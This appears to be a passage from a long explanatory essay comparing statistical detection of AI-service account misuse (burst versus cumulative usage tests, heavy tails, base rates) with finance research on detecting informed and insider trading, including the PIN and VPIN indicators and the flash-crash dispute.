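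Higher criticism does not identify the misusers. Only about one in six of the accounts above 3.3 would be misusers, so the provider would need other evidence to find them, perhaps from grouping similar requests as Brown and colleagues do. Donoho and Jin also describe combinations of rarity and weakness for which no test can detect the signal.

### What breaks the formulas

All these calculations assume normal, independent scores and a correct baseline, but AI traffic does not fit these assumptions well. *ServeGen* (2025) found that requests to models in commercial use often arrive in clusters. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning. One model's traffic was bursty for two days straight, while another's showed no bursts for a whole day. *FineServe* (2026) concludes that burstiness is inherent in how people use these models, not the result of a few odd days.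 These results describe traffic to whole models. Traffic from a single account is probably more erratic, because it averages over fewer users.

Heavy tails, meaning that extreme days occur more often than in a normal distribution, harm the burst test most. If daily scores follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance, the busiest-day test flags 20% of innocent accounts instead of 1%. Restoring the 1% rate requires raising the threshold from 3.69 to about 7.3, which cuts the power against the one-day burst of d = 5 from 90% to less than 3%. The total's false-alarm rate stays close to 1% because the extremes largely average out over 90 days. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) makes a related point about computer networks, where traffic varies greatly over short periods but is more stable when added up over hours or days.

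The total is more vulnerable to slow changes. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that for many models busy periods tend to follow busy periods. If each day's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each further day, the total's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 9%. If the monitor corrects the threshold to bring the rate back to 1%, the total detects the 90-day increase of d = 0.5 about two-thirds of the time.

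An error in the baseline has a similar effect. An innocent account whose average use has grown by a quarter of a standard deviation has a 52% chance of exceeding the threshold for total use, but less than a 3% chance of exceeding the threshold for the busiest day. The provider could update the baseline regularly, but then a patient misuser's activity becomes part of it. Axelsson (2000) warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that an attacker may be able to train a detector to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. An account that misuses the model from its first day has no innocent record, so the provider can only compare it with other accounts.

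Daily and weekly cycles can hide bursts as well as imitate them. Suppose an office sends 84 requests every weekday and none at weekends, averaging 60 a day. If somebody steals the office's API key and sends 84 requests on a Sunday, the count looks normal unless the monitor compares Sundays with other Sundays. A quarter has only about 13 Sundays from which to estimate that baseline.

Accounts also get busy at the same time, such as after a product launch, so false alarms arrive in clusters. Even a tiny correlation between accounts can make population totals much more variable. If the correlation between any two of a million accounts is 0.0001, the standard deviation of their combined activity is about ten times what it would be if they were independent.

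Providers can reduce some of these problems by setting thresholds from real records instead of the normal distribution. Donoho and Jin's analysis of gene data shows how large the difference can be. For a set of leukaemia samples, simulations based on the normal distribution gave a probability of about 5 in 100,000 that chance alone had produced the result. Shuffling the actual data to remove any real effect gave a probability of about 1 in 100. A provider with a million accounts has 90 million account-days per quarter, which is enough to measure even a one-in-9,000 tail directly if the accounts are similar. Because a student's account behaves differently from a bank's, the provider would first have to sort accounts into groups.

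### The base rate

In the earlier example of 100 misusers among a million accounts, a detector with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate per quarter flags 90 misusers and about 10,000 innocent accounts. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is therefore correct, whether the detector measures bursts or totals.

Axelsson made the same argument about attacks on computer networks. In his example, a small installation produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless entries if two-thirds of its alarms were to be correct. Research he cited on power station and factory operators suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings were false.

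If scores were normally distributed, the provider could cut false flags from 10,000 to 100 by raising the busiest-day threshold from 3.69 to 4.73. Power against one-day bursts of d = 5 would fall from 90% to 61%, and about 38% of flags would be correct. For bursts one standard deviation larger, power would be back at 90%. But with the heavy-tailed distribution, the same reduction in false flags would require a threshold of about 19, and the provider would then detect only very large bursts.

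Another response is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. If the provider acted only on accounts that two detectors had flagged, each with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would have 81 correct flags and 100 false ones. This assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. Two measures of volume would probably flag the same growing company, so the provider would learn more by combining a volume test with a classifier applied to the content of the requests.

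## Do standard measures detect trades that are known to have been informed?

To test whether a measure detects informed trading, researchers need to know which trades were informed. Market data don't show this, so economists often had to assume that certain investors, such as large institutions, knew more than others. But researchers can identify some actual informed trades from the reports that American law requires from activist investors and from the files of insider-trading prosecutions.

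Most of the measures researchers have tested gauge illiquidity, meaning how much it costs to trade a share and how far each trade moves the price. According to the models of Kyle and of Glosten and Milgrom, a stock should become less liquid when insiders trade it. Besides Kyle's lambda and the quoted spread, researchers use the effective spread, which is twice the distance between the price a customer pays and the midpoint of the bid and the ask. With a bid of $99 and an ask of $101, a purchase at $100.50 has an effective spread of $1. Amihud illiquidity, which needs only daily data, is the size of the day's price change divided by the amount of money traded. Researchers also use order imbalance, which is 0.2 if 600 of a day's 1,000 trades are purchases and 400 are sales.

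### Activists who had to report their purchases

In the years that Collin-Dufresne and Fos studied, an investor who acquired more than 5% of an American company and wanted to influence its management had ten days to file a form called Schedule 13D. The form lists the date, price and size of each trade in the previous 60 days. The 2015 published version of their study covers 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010, and the 2012 working paper covers 1,725 from 2001 to 2010.

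The activists knew they planned to intervene, and the market did not. This information was valuable, because the stocks rose about 6% more than the market from ten days before the filing to one day after it. Activists traded on one day in every two or three, and on those days they accounted for about a quarter of all trading in the stock. If the standard measures worked, they should have risen. The working paper gives these averages.

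| | Days without activist trades | Days with activist trades |
|---|---|---|
| Return compared with the market | −0.04% | 0.62% |
| Kyle's lambda | 16.85 | 12.35 |
| Price impact after five minutes | 0.62% | 0.50% |
| Amihud illiquidity | 0.339 | 0.244 |

All three measures of illiquidity fell, lambda by 27%, price impact by 19% and Amihud illiquidity by 28%. In the larger sample, price impact was also about 30% below its average. The stocks became more liquid relative to others of the same size, industry and exchange as well.

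Prices responded to the buying, as the first row shows, but the difference is only about two-thirds of a percentage point. In Ahern's sample of companies, described below, the median stock moved 1.5% up or down on a typical day. Researchers can see the activists' effect by averaging over thousands of days, but someone watching one stock on one day could not.

Collin-Dufresne and Fos offer two explanations for the fall in illiquidity. Activists may have chosen days when other people were trading heavily, or their own buying may have attracted other traders and so made the stock more liquid. To separate the two, the working paper looks at trading in the whole American stock market, which one activist can hardly influence. Activists were more likely to trade on days when market-wide volume was high and share prices did poorly, so at least some of the effect came from their choice of days.

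For example, Carl Icahn's fund bought 49 million shares of Chesapeake Energy, about 7.5% of the company, on 18 trading days in 2012. Amihud illiquidity averaged 38% lower on those days than on the other days of the 60-day period. The price rose by about 5% on the day of the filing and the next trading day.

The second explanation is that activists often used limit orders. A market order trades immediately at the best available price, while a limit order sets a price and trades only if somebody accepts it. An activist who bids $99 and waits will buy from people in a hurry to sell, and will earn the spread instead of paying it. In a summary of the research, Fos writes that activists used limit orders extensively, especially before they reached 5%. Limit orders also distort measures of order imbalance. Public records do not state which side started a trade, so researchers infer it from the price.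 They usually count trades near the ask as purchases and trades near the bid as sales, so they would count the activist's purchase at $99 as a sale.

Once activists owned more than 5% of a company's shares, they had at most ten days left before the filing, and their average purchase on days when they traded rose from 0.3% to 0.8% of the shares. Nearly all the measures in the working paper still failed to detect this faster buying and instead indicated that the stocks were more liquid on the days when activists traded. Ahern notes that this pattern weakened when activists were short of time.

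### Four days' notice or forty-three

Ahern studied insiders who usually could not control when their secret became public. The sample contains 410 events in 312 companies between 1996 and 2013, from cases that the SEC and the Justice Department filed between 2009 and 2013. An event is one piece of secret information, such as a merger (52% of the sample) or an earnings report (28%). The data cover about 48,000 company-days, from 120 days before each announcement to two days before it, and insiders traded on 4.6% of those days.

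In the 40 days before good news, the share of events in which an insider traded on a given day rose from about 5% to about 30%. Prices rose by roughly 8%, and volume grew substantially. Order imbalance and the measures of illiquidity stayed flat or fell slightly.

Simple averages like these could mislead, because some companies are always illiquid and some things always change as an announcement approaches. Ahern therefore used two sets of controls. Event fixed effects compare each day with other days before the same announcement, which removes the effect of any permanent feature of the company. Event-day fixed effects compare each day with days at the same distance from other announcements, such as five days before. The regressions also adjust for the stock's volume, the size of its price change and movements in the whole market.

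With both sets of controls, none of the seven main measures was significantly related to insider trading at the 5% level. With event fixed effects alone, lambda was significantly lower on days when insiders traded, as it had been on days when activists traded.

The results changed when Ahern took account of urgency. The median time from the leak to the announcement was nine days. Events above the median averaged 43 days and those below it averaged about four. Instead of simply splitting the sample there, the main regression lets the relationship vary with urgency:

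chance of insider trading = βI + φ(I × U) + controls

I is the measure of illiquidity or imbalance, and U is one divided by the number of days between the leak and the announcement. A positive φ means that a high value of the measure is a better sign of insider trading when the secret is short-lived. φ was positive and significant for six of the seven measures.

The effect is small, however. For order imbalance, β is −0.015 and φ is 0.095, and the standard deviation of the measure is 0.115. These estimates imply that an increase of one standard deviation raises the chance of insider trading that day by about 0.4 percentage points if the secret leaked two days before the announcement, and by 0.1 points if it leaked four days before. With a lead of 43 days, the same increase lowers the chance by about 0.15 points. (β is not significantly different from zero, so the point at which the sign changes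 is uncertain.)

Ahern also measured urgency by the number of days left until the announcement and found larger effects. When little time remained, a quoted spread one standard deviation above normal raised the chance of insider trading, which averaged 4.6%, by 0.6 percentage points. This result is useful for testing a theory but would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Every company in the sample had insider trading at some point. If insiders traded on one company-day in 10,000 across the whole market, the same proportional increase would bring the chance to only about 1.1 in 10,000.

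The signal may be so weak because insiders do too little of the trading to move order imbalance much. In the cases Kacperczyk and Pagnotta studied, insiders made up about a tenth of a stock's volume on the days they traded. If the insider only bought and everyone else's trades balanced, order imbalance would rise from zero to 0.1, less than one ordinary standard deviation. On most days other people's trades don't balance, and the insider's trades may cancel part of that imbalance.

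These results are also hard to use in practice. Ahern knew the date of the leak from court records and the date of the announcement from later news. A regulator watching the market on the day would usually know neither, and so couldn't tell whether to look for a high or a low lambda.

The time interval also matters, even at a scale of minutes. Ahern calculated lambda in eight ways, four from individual trades and four from five-minute totals. Under the stricter measure of urgency, based on the leak date, only two versions remained significant, and both used individual trades.

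### The bias in studying people who were caught

Prosecutors' files contain only the insiders whom somebody noticed, which can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose there are 100 hurried insiders and 100 patient ones, and regulators catch 40 of the hurried ones but only five of the patient ones. A new measure detects half of the hurried insiders and 5% of the patient ones, so its true power is 27.5%. Its power would appear to be 45% if it were tested on the 45 people in the files. The exaggeration would be greater if regulators had used the same measure to find those cases.

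Ahern's test uses differences in how authorities find cases. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, screens the market for unusual trading with a program called SONAR. The FBI relies more on traditional investigation. Once investigators have identified one insider, they find others through phone records, emails and interviews, so members of large networks are less likely to have attracted attention through their trades alone.

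Ahern derived from this four indicators of how a case probably came to light: whether FINRA took part, whether the FBI took part, how many insiders traded on the event, and how large their network was. The regression tests whether each measure's relationship with urgent insider trading differs between the two kinds of case. For example, if spreads seem to detect insiders only because SONAR uses spreads, they should perform better in FINRA cases than in others.

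In the 2018 working paper, the results for spreads and price impact depended on whether FINRA was involved, and lambda was no longer significant in cases without FINRA. Order imbalance passed all four tests, as did the autocorrelation of order flow, which measures how often purchases follow purchases and sales follow sales.

The direction of the autocorrelation result depended on how much time insiders had. For secrets with a long lead, purchases were more likely to follow purchases, as one would expect if an insider split a large purchase into smaller ones. When insiders were short of time, purchases were less likely to follow purchases. Ahern's explanation is that a dealer already expects another purchase after a run of them, and so learns less from it than from an unexpected one.

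The list of successful measures changed before publication. In a June 2018 revision, they were still order imbalance and autocorrelation. In the version published in 2020, they are order imbalance and the effective spread, although in the first version the effective spread was among the measures that depended on FINRA's involvement. Foucault, in *Paper Spotlight*, attributes the failure of the other measures to insiders' timing and to sampling bias. Order imbalance is the only measure on both lists, and according to the published version, it too fails when information is long-lasting.

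Ahern's test can show whether the way regulators caught people affects the results, but it cannot include anyone they never caught. Finding no difference between two groups of cases is also weak evidence when the effect itself is small. The days without known insider trading may include insider trades that nobody discovered, which would make a good measure look worse. Ahern argues that this problem is limited because regulators who find one insider trade usually search the other days before the same announcement.

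The activists provide a partial check on this bias because the law required all of them to report, so their presence in the data did not depend on a regulator noticing unusual trades. The measures failed completely in that sample. This doesn't prove that bias explains the better results for prosecuted insiders, because activists also had more time and could decide when to reveal themselves.

An AI provider has the same problem if it tests a new detector on accounts that its existing detectors flagged. It could follow Ahern and record how each case came to light, then compare the detector's performance on cases found through volume alerts with its performance on cases reported by victims, police or informants.

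### Volume, prices and options

Options data may also reveal informed trades, since insiders' trades are harder to hide there. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2017), in *Chasing Private Information*, tested measures from the stock and options markets on their 5,058 prosecuted trades. They compared each day an insider traded with a period 21 to 35 trading days earlier. To remove changes shared by similar companies, they subtracted the average for companies of similar size in the same industry.

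Six of nine stock measures changed significantly on the days insiders traded, but only one, the range between the day's highest and lowest prices, moved in the direction theory predicts. The quoted spread, order imbalance and Amihud illiquidity all fell. In options, seven of eight measures changed, and more of them moved as predicted. Volume and implied volatility (the future price movement implied by an option's price) both rose.

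The most reliable measures divided option volume by stock volume. Unlike either volume alone, this ratio stays the same when trading in both markets doubles. Uninformed people often bet on the direction of a company's earnings before a scheduled report, and the separate stock and option measures performed worse before such reports than before unscheduled news. The ratios performed almost equally well before both. A provider could similarly track the share of an account's requests that involve scanning networks for weaknesses, so that a busy week at work would not by itself look like an attack.

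In an earlier version with 3,586 trades, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta concluded that volume was more informative than prices or trading costs, and options more informative than stocks. The conclusion about options has changed less since then. In 2017 they found unusual volume only in options, but in the version published in 2019 they reported it in both markets. They also reported that spreads on days with insider trading were 10% lower in stocks and 20% lower in options.

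These results may partly reflect careless insiders, since the measures were worse at detecting traders with more expertise. Ahern adds that sophisticated insiders avoid options because the SEC treats some option purchases, such as short-dated bets on a large price rise, as strong evidence of insider trading. If users of an AI system learned which kinds of request attracted attention, the provider could expect them to avoid those requests too.

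Kacperczyk and Pagnotta also tested whether studying only cases that were caught had biased their results. Since 2011 the SEC has run a programme that pays whistleblowers for original information. Cases from the programme began with a tip, so unusual market data probably did not prompt the investigation. Of 166 cases filed from 2011 to 2015, 37 came through the programme. Seven of the nine stock measures and all the option measures behaved much the same in those cases as in the rest. With only 37 cases, however, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

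### Why two studies of insiders disagree

Ahern found that order imbalance was higher when insiders with urgent information traded. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that it was lower when insiders traded. The stocks also looked more liquid, even when the insider had received the tip within three trading days of the announcement and so had little opportunity to choose a convenient day. In 2016 Kacperczyk and Pagnotta took results of this kind as a reason to doubt that insiders' choice of when to trade explained the pattern.

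The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparison days. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta compare the days when insiders trade with ordinary days at least a month earlier, which are further from the announcement. In Ahern's data, illiquidity falls gradually as announcements approach. If stocks become more liquid before announcements for any reason, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's comparison will make insider days look unusually liquid. Ahern's event-day fixed effects remove this bias, but adjusting for similar companies does not, because those companies are not about to make the same announcement.

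Whether insiders knew the deadline may also matter. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's main tests exclude trades made less than four days before a scheduled announcement, so many of the short-lived secrets in those tests probably concerned mergers and other unscheduled news. Someone who hears about a merger three days before it becomes public may believe the announcement is weeks away. In Ahern's sample, earnings reports made up 37% of the urgent events and 19% of the others, so insiders in the urgent group were more likely to know how long they had.

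By 2019 Kacperczyk and Pagnotta had moved closer to the timing explanation, reporting that informed traders choose days with high uninformed volume. They also gave a role to limit orders and to dealers' uncertainty about whether there is any news. Studies disagree about short-lived secrets, so Ahern's urgency result still rests mainly on one sample and one research design. The evidence that patient traders escape the standard measures is stronger, because it comes from both activists and prosecuted insiders.

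Patient trading may still leave traces in option prices. In *Informed trading and option prices*, Collin-Dufresne, Fos and Muravyev found that implied volatility fell on days when activists accumulated shares. This makes sense because the stock's volatility dropped by about 10% once an activist filed. But implied volatility rose for the insiders in prosecuted cases. An alarm set for high implied volatility would therefore catch some people with a merger tip and miss the activists.

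### Training a classifier on known cases

When two groups of informed traders move a measure in opposite directions, its average may not change, but a classifier that considers several measures together can still find a pattern. Suppose that on ordinary days lambda is high half the time and volume is high half the time, independently. Hurried insiders tend to produce high lambda on low-volume days, while patient ones choose high-volume days with low lambda. Each of these two combinations accounts for 40% of informed days, and each of the other two for 10%.

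Lambda is then high on exactly half of the informed days, and so is volume, so neither measure is useful alone. But a rule that flags the two suspicious combinations would catch 80% of informed days and flag 50% of ordinary ones. The rule would raise far too many false alarms for practical use, but it shows that a combination of measures can contain evidence that no single measure does.

Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024), in *Informed Trading Intensity*, trained a machine-learning model on a class of trades known to be informed. The model's output, informed trading intensity, rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news. They attribute the measure's effectiveness to nonlinearities and to interactions between informed trading, volume and volatility. Bogousslavsky's *Data* page provides daily scores for each stock from 1993 to July 2019, intended for studying changes within one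 stock over time.

The increase before announcements is encouraging because Ahern's standard measures stayed flat or fell in the same period. But it is indirect evidence, since the researchers do not know who was trading before most of those announcements. It also does not show how often the score would raise false alarms if a regulator used it to choose people to investigate.

Bogousslavsky and colleagues also use their approach to study impatient informed trading. A classifier trained with a single label for all informed trades has to learn both patient and impatient patterns at once. Activists' reports provide a way to separate the two. In the years that Collin-Dufresne and Fos studied, an investor could buy slowly before reaching 5%, but then had only ten days before the filing was due. Classifiers trained separately on these two periods would learn patient and hurried buying, respectively.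 An AI provider could divide its confirmed cases similarly, such as by separating stolen API keys from long-running scams.

A trained classifier is also limited by its examples. If nearly all the confirmed cases involve hurried trading, the classifier will have little chance to learn what patient trading looks like, however many measures it combines.

### Whose orders they are

Nearly all the measures in these studies pool the market's trades without identifying who made them. They failed to detect activists, but anyone who could see the orders by customer would have noticed a single buyer taking a quarter of the volume on many days over several weeks.

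*Informed Trading under the Microscope* (Ha, Hu and Tang, 2025) provides evidence that it matters whose trades are measured. The study measured the combined daily trades of hedge funds (private investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions) in American stocks from 1993 to 2022. Hedge funds' trading before corporate events and news predicted which stocks would then do unusually well or badly. The trading of other institutions did not, and neither did the trading of all institutions combined, so adding the hedge funds' trades to the rest hid the information in them. That information was not necessarily illegal, since hedge funds increasingly used sources such as satellite images.

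## Do real-time imbalance indicators measure hidden information or only heavy trading?

Most people who watch a market cannot see who placed each order, so they rely on counts of purchases and sales. Two well-known indicators use these counts to estimate how much trading is informed. PIN, the probability of informed trading, usually summarises a year of data. VPIN, a later version, is meant to give a live warning. Both depend on order imbalance, the measure that held up best in Ahern's tests on insiders with short-lived secrets. Critics argue that both mostly reflect heavy trading.

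### Estimating informed trading from a year of orders

PIN comes from a model that David Easley, Nicholas Kiefer, Maureen O'Hara and Joseph Paperman published in 1996. Each day there is a probability α that some traders receive private news. If they do, they place μ orders on average, which are all purchases when the news is good and all sales when it is bad. Uninformed traders place an average of ε_b purchases and ε_s sales every day, whether or not there is news. The share of orders that come from informed traders is

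PIN = αμ/(αμ + ε_b + ε_s)

Suppose private news arrives on 40% of days, informed traders place 100 orders on each of those days, and uninformed traders place 80 purchases and 80 sales every day. Informed traders account for 40 of the 200 orders on an average day, so PIN is 0.2. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) show in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* that when good and bad news are equally likely, the spread a dealer needs at the start of the day is PIN times the difference between the share's two possible values. The share in the earlier example will be worth $90 or $110, so the spread is $4, the same as when two customers in ten were informed.

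Researchers can't observe α, μ or the two ε's directly, so they estimate the values that best explain the recorded counts. In the example, days should fall into three groups: about 80 purchases and 80 sales when there is no news, 180 and 80 when the news is good, and 80 and 180 when it is bad. Estimating how common each group is takes many days of data, usually a year's worth. PIN is therefore an aggregate statistic and does not distinguish steady informed trading from bursts. If news arrived on only 4% of days but brought 1,000 informed orders each time, PIN would still be 0.2.

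### A placebo made from volume

Researchers can also use the fitted model to calculate the probability that private news arrived on a particular day. Duarte, Hu and Young (2018), in *A comparison of some structural models of private information arrival*, tested whether this probability reflects more than above-average turnover, meaning the number of trades. They used about 1,060 New York Stock Exchange stocks a year from 1993 to 2012. As a placebo, they created a variable that equals one on days when a stock's turnover is above its average for the year and zero otherwise. Turnover also rises when investors rebalance their portfolios, respond to taxes or disagree, so a good detector of private news should not agree closely with the placebo.

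For the median stock, the placebo explained 59% of the variation in the PIN score. The score was typically about 6% on days with below-average turnover and 79% on other days. A more flexible measure of turnover explained 64%. Adding order imbalance and price changes, which should matter if the score reflects private news, raised this only to 66%. After 2006, the placebo alone explained more than 70%.

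The fault comes from the model's assumption that daily counts of uninformed trades follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. For Exxon Mobil in 2012, the fitted model implied an average of 62,269 trades on days without news, with a standard deviation of only about 250. But 95% of days had between 35,000 and 104,000 trades. Only private news can raise expected trading in the model, so an ordinary busy day is treated as almost certain evidence of private news.

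The small example has the same flaw. On a day with 120 purchases and 120 sales, the formula gives a 4% probability of private news. With 130 of each, the probability is 99%. Trading is balanced on both days, and the second has only 20 more orders.

### Models that allow for busy days

An earlier extension of PIN allowed two levels of uninformed trading, but a similar placebo still explained 54% of its daily score. Duarte and colleagues therefore tested two other models. The first, their own generalised PIN (GPIN), lets uninformed trading vary continuously from day to day and assumes that informed trading grows in proportion to it. A busy day with balanced buying and selling is then normal, and the evidence for private news is an unusual share of purchases or sales.

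The second, by Elizabeth Odders-White and Mark Ready, combines order imbalance with price changes during the day and overnight. If purchases by informed traders have pushed up the price and their news becomes public after the market closes, the price should rise further overnight. If the purchases came from uninformed traders, the price should fall back.

Turnover explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in these two models' scores. Adding order imbalance and price changes raised that to 35% for GPIN and 43% for the Odders-White and Ready model. Duarte and colleagues also examined 32,944 trades by company insiders who did not follow a regular yearly pattern. Both scores rose on the day of the trade, but the GPIN score also jumped on some later days, such as the fifth and sixteenth, when there was no obvious reason to expect private news.

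They then looked at whether price changes lasted, since a price that moves on real information should be less likely to reverse. When the Odders-White and Ready score was one standard deviation higher, the next day's reversal was 65% smaller. For GPIN, it was 6% smaller. However, the better model needs the overnight price change, so it cannot raise an alarm while the insider is still trading that day. The rise around insider trades is also an average over nearly 33,000 cases, so it doesn't show how often either score would catch a single insider.

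### How VPIN works

VPIN stands for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. Easley and colleagues designed it for markets with too many trades for PIN to be practical, and tested it mainly on the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract for betting on an index of American shares.

The first step is to divide trading into buckets of equal volume, each typically a fiftieth of an average day's trading. Buckets fill faster when the market is busy. On 6 May 2010, the day of a brief market crash, there were 137 buckets instead of the usual 50.

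They then estimate how much of each bucket's volume was purchases. Their method, bulk classification, divides the price change over each minute by the usual standard deviation of such changes. If the price did not change, they count half of that minute's volume as purchases and half as sales. If it rose by one standard deviation, they count 84% as purchases, which is the share of a normal distribution that lies below one standard deviation above the mean.

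The last step is to measure how unbalanced the buckets are. A bucket with 7,000 purchases and 3,000 sales has an imbalance of 4,000 out of 10,000, or 0.4. VPIN is the average over the most recent n buckets, usually 50:

VPIN = Σ|V_B − V_S|/(nV)

V_B and V_S are the volumes bought and sold in each bucket, and V is the bucket's size. In the model behind PIN, the average imbalance is roughly αμ and the average total volume is αμ + 2ε, so the ratio of the two approximates PIN.

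VPIN changes with every new bucket, but it dilutes short bursts because it averages over about a day's normal volume. For the E-mini, it was usually about 0.23. If one bucket consisted entirely of purchases while the other 49 stayed at 0.23, VPIN would rise only to about 0.245. Easley and colleagues found that starting the first bucket at a different minute typically changed VPIN by up to 0.015, about as much as this burst would, and they considered that change negligible.

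VPIN also doesn't reflect the direction of an imbalance. Fifty buckets with 7,000 purchases and 3,000 sales each give a VPIN of 0.4. If half of those buckets had 3,000 purchases and 7,000 sales instead, VPIN would be the same, even though the day's total purchases and sales would be equal.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, reported that VPIN had shown a growing danger to dealers in the hours and days before, and that by 2:30 p.m. New York time, two minutes before the crash began, it had reached the highest level in the E-mini's history. In the 2012 paper, they reported that it had entered the top 10% of its readings at least two hours before the crash. They suggested that regulators could use VPIN to decide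 when to slow or halt trading. They had applied for a patent on it.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated the indicator from the exchange's record of every E-mini trade from January 2008 to July 2010. VPIN rose on the morning of the crash but reached its record high only after the crash had subsided. Its level just before the crash had already been exceeded on 26 earlier days, or 4.3% of the days in the record. The version with bulk classification had exceeded its own pre-crash level on 49 days, or 8.1%. An alarm set at the pre-crash level would have given a false warning once a month on average, or every two or three weeks with bulk classification.

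Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an extreme reading. Easley and colleagues compared VPIN with all its past readings, of which there are about 50 a day. As Andersen and Bondarenko point out in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), a level that only 1% of readings exceed may be passed on far more than 1% of days. In their data, the bulk version passed that level on 3.1% of days and the top-10% level on about 16%. The busiest-day test needed a stricter threshold for the same reason.

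Andersen and Bondarenko also compared VPIN with a simpler warning, the VIX, which measures the volatility implied by option prices. They divided the VIX by its average over the previous 21 days. Half an hour before the crash, this ratio was already near its 99th percentile, while the bulk version of VPIN was at about its 80th.

### Does VPIN add anything to volume and volatility?

The two sides agree that high VPIN tends to precede high volatility, but they disagree about why. The 2011 version of VPIN counted a whole minute's volume as purchases if the price rose and as sales if it fell. When trading speeds up, fewer minutes fill each bucket, so chance imbalances cancel out less. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each minute counted as purchases or sales. With 16 equally busy minutes in a bucket, the average imbalance would be about 0.20. If trading were four times as fast, each bucket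 would contain four minutes and the average would rise to 0.375, even though the coin was still fair. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the pace of trading explained almost all the systematic variation in this version.

Bulk classification creates a similar link with volatility. It infers the imbalance in each minute from the size of the price change, so a high VPIN partly reflects recent large price changes. Volatile periods tend to continue, so any measure of current volatility helps to predict future volatility. Easley and colleagues had argued that faster trading should not change the expected imbalance. When they varied the length of the time intervals, the imbalance rose gradually as fewer intervals made up a bucket, but they judged the effect unimportant for intervals of reasonable length.

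Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) tested this more directly in *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification*. Using five years of best bid and ask records for the E-mini, they identified whether the buyer or seller had initiated the trade in more than 99.9% of cases. When they calculated VPIN from these classifications, high values preceded lower volatility, the opposite of what the theory predicts. VPIN calculated with bulk classification predicted higher volatility only because the classification errors grew with volume and volatility, and it had no additional predictive power once they controlled for both. Bulk classification also produced large apparent imbalances at the open and close of regular trading, when markets are busiest, although the true imbalance was flat throughout the day.

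In a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that the criticism was incorrect and that independent research refuted it. They accused Andersen and Bondarenko of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate". They also argued that isolated earlier peaks were irrelevant because VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko could not reproduce this. In their data, neither version of VPIN had reached that level by the time the crash began.

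Easley and colleagues cited a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where López de Prado was an affiliate. The study tested 16,000 combinations of settings on many futures contracts. With well-chosen settings, volatility was above average 93% of the time after VPIN entered its top 1%. Andersen and Bondarenko objected that the study had no benchmark. In their own data, they could do better using volatility alone: whenever the volatility of the S&P 500 future was in its top 5%, it was above average in the next period. The comparison is not exact, because they tested one market and the laboratory tested many, but it shows that 93% was easy to reach.

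Easley and colleagues, who developed VPIN, have a better argument. Knowing who initiated a trade does not reveal who was informed, since an informed trader can place a limit order and wait, as many activist investors do. When they classified trades one by one, VPIN fell to unusually low levels immediately after the crash, while the market rose by more than 4%. They doubted that buying and selling could have been so balanced. Kang, Kwon and Kim, in *Flow Toxicity of High Frequency Trading and Its Impact on Price Volatility*, later found that VPIN strongly predicted short-term volatility in Korean index futures. They also found that the side bulk classification identified as the initiator traded at better prices than the actual initiator, as one would expect if the method partly picks out informed traders.

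It therefore remains open whether bulk classification identifies informed traders better than the standard methods do. On the two claims that made VPIN famous, the evidence favours Andersen and Bondarenko. VPIN reached its record high after the crash, and in the E-mini data it added no information beyond volume and volatility. But both sides judged VPIN mainly by whether volatility followed, and volatility can rise without anyone trading on private information. Neither side tested VPIN on trades known to have been informed.

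Andersen and Bondarenko's results still suggest that order imbalance has some value. They found that the running total of purchases minus sales moved closely with prices, and that a version of VPIN that let opposite imbalances cancel helped to detect the momentum of orders around the crash.

### Information that changes from minute to minute

If the information in trades comes in bursts, an average over a day will miss much of it. Joel Hasbrouck's standard model for measuring this information estimates how much a typical trade changes the price in the long run, and assumes that this effect is constant throughout the period studied. Campigli, Bormetti and Lillo (2022), in *Measuring price impact and information content of trades in a time-varying setting*, let the immediate price impact change after every trade. In ten American stocks, it was highest at the start of the day and then declined,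 with large, brief fluctuations. A trade's lasting effect also depended on recent trades and prices, so a purchase raised the price less if these had already pointed to a rise.

Yueshen and Zhang's preliminary draft *Dynamic Trade Informativeness* (2018) applied a similar idea to 300 American stocks over one year. An unexpected purchase of $10,000 permanently raised the price by 2.76 hundredths of a percent on average, but the effect varied from trade to trade, with a standard deviation of 0.73 hundredths. A constant estimate would miss this variation, which accounted for about 24% of lasting price changes.

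Their results also show that the information in each trade does not simply follow volume. Trading is usually heavy at both the open and the close, but the information in each trade was about 20% above its daily average at the open and 10% to 15% below it at the close. An indicator that rises with volume would therefore raise alarms in the last minutes of the day, when the average trade is least informative.

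Yueshen and Zhang also examined 58 days on which the Federal Reserve made an announcement at 2 p.m. Trades became more informative two or three minutes beforehand, less so just before the announcement, and then more informative again for six or seven minutes. Over the nine minutes around the announcement, trades carried about 6.5% more information than on other days. If trading were spread evenly over the day, those nine minutes would raise the daily average by only 0.15%.

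This is direct evidence that a short window can reveal something a daily average hides. But the increase was only a quarter of the usual variation between trades. Yueshen and Zhang could see it because they knew when to look and averaged the same few minutes over hundreds of stocks and dozens of days. Someone watching a single stock without knowing the time in advance would probably have missed it.

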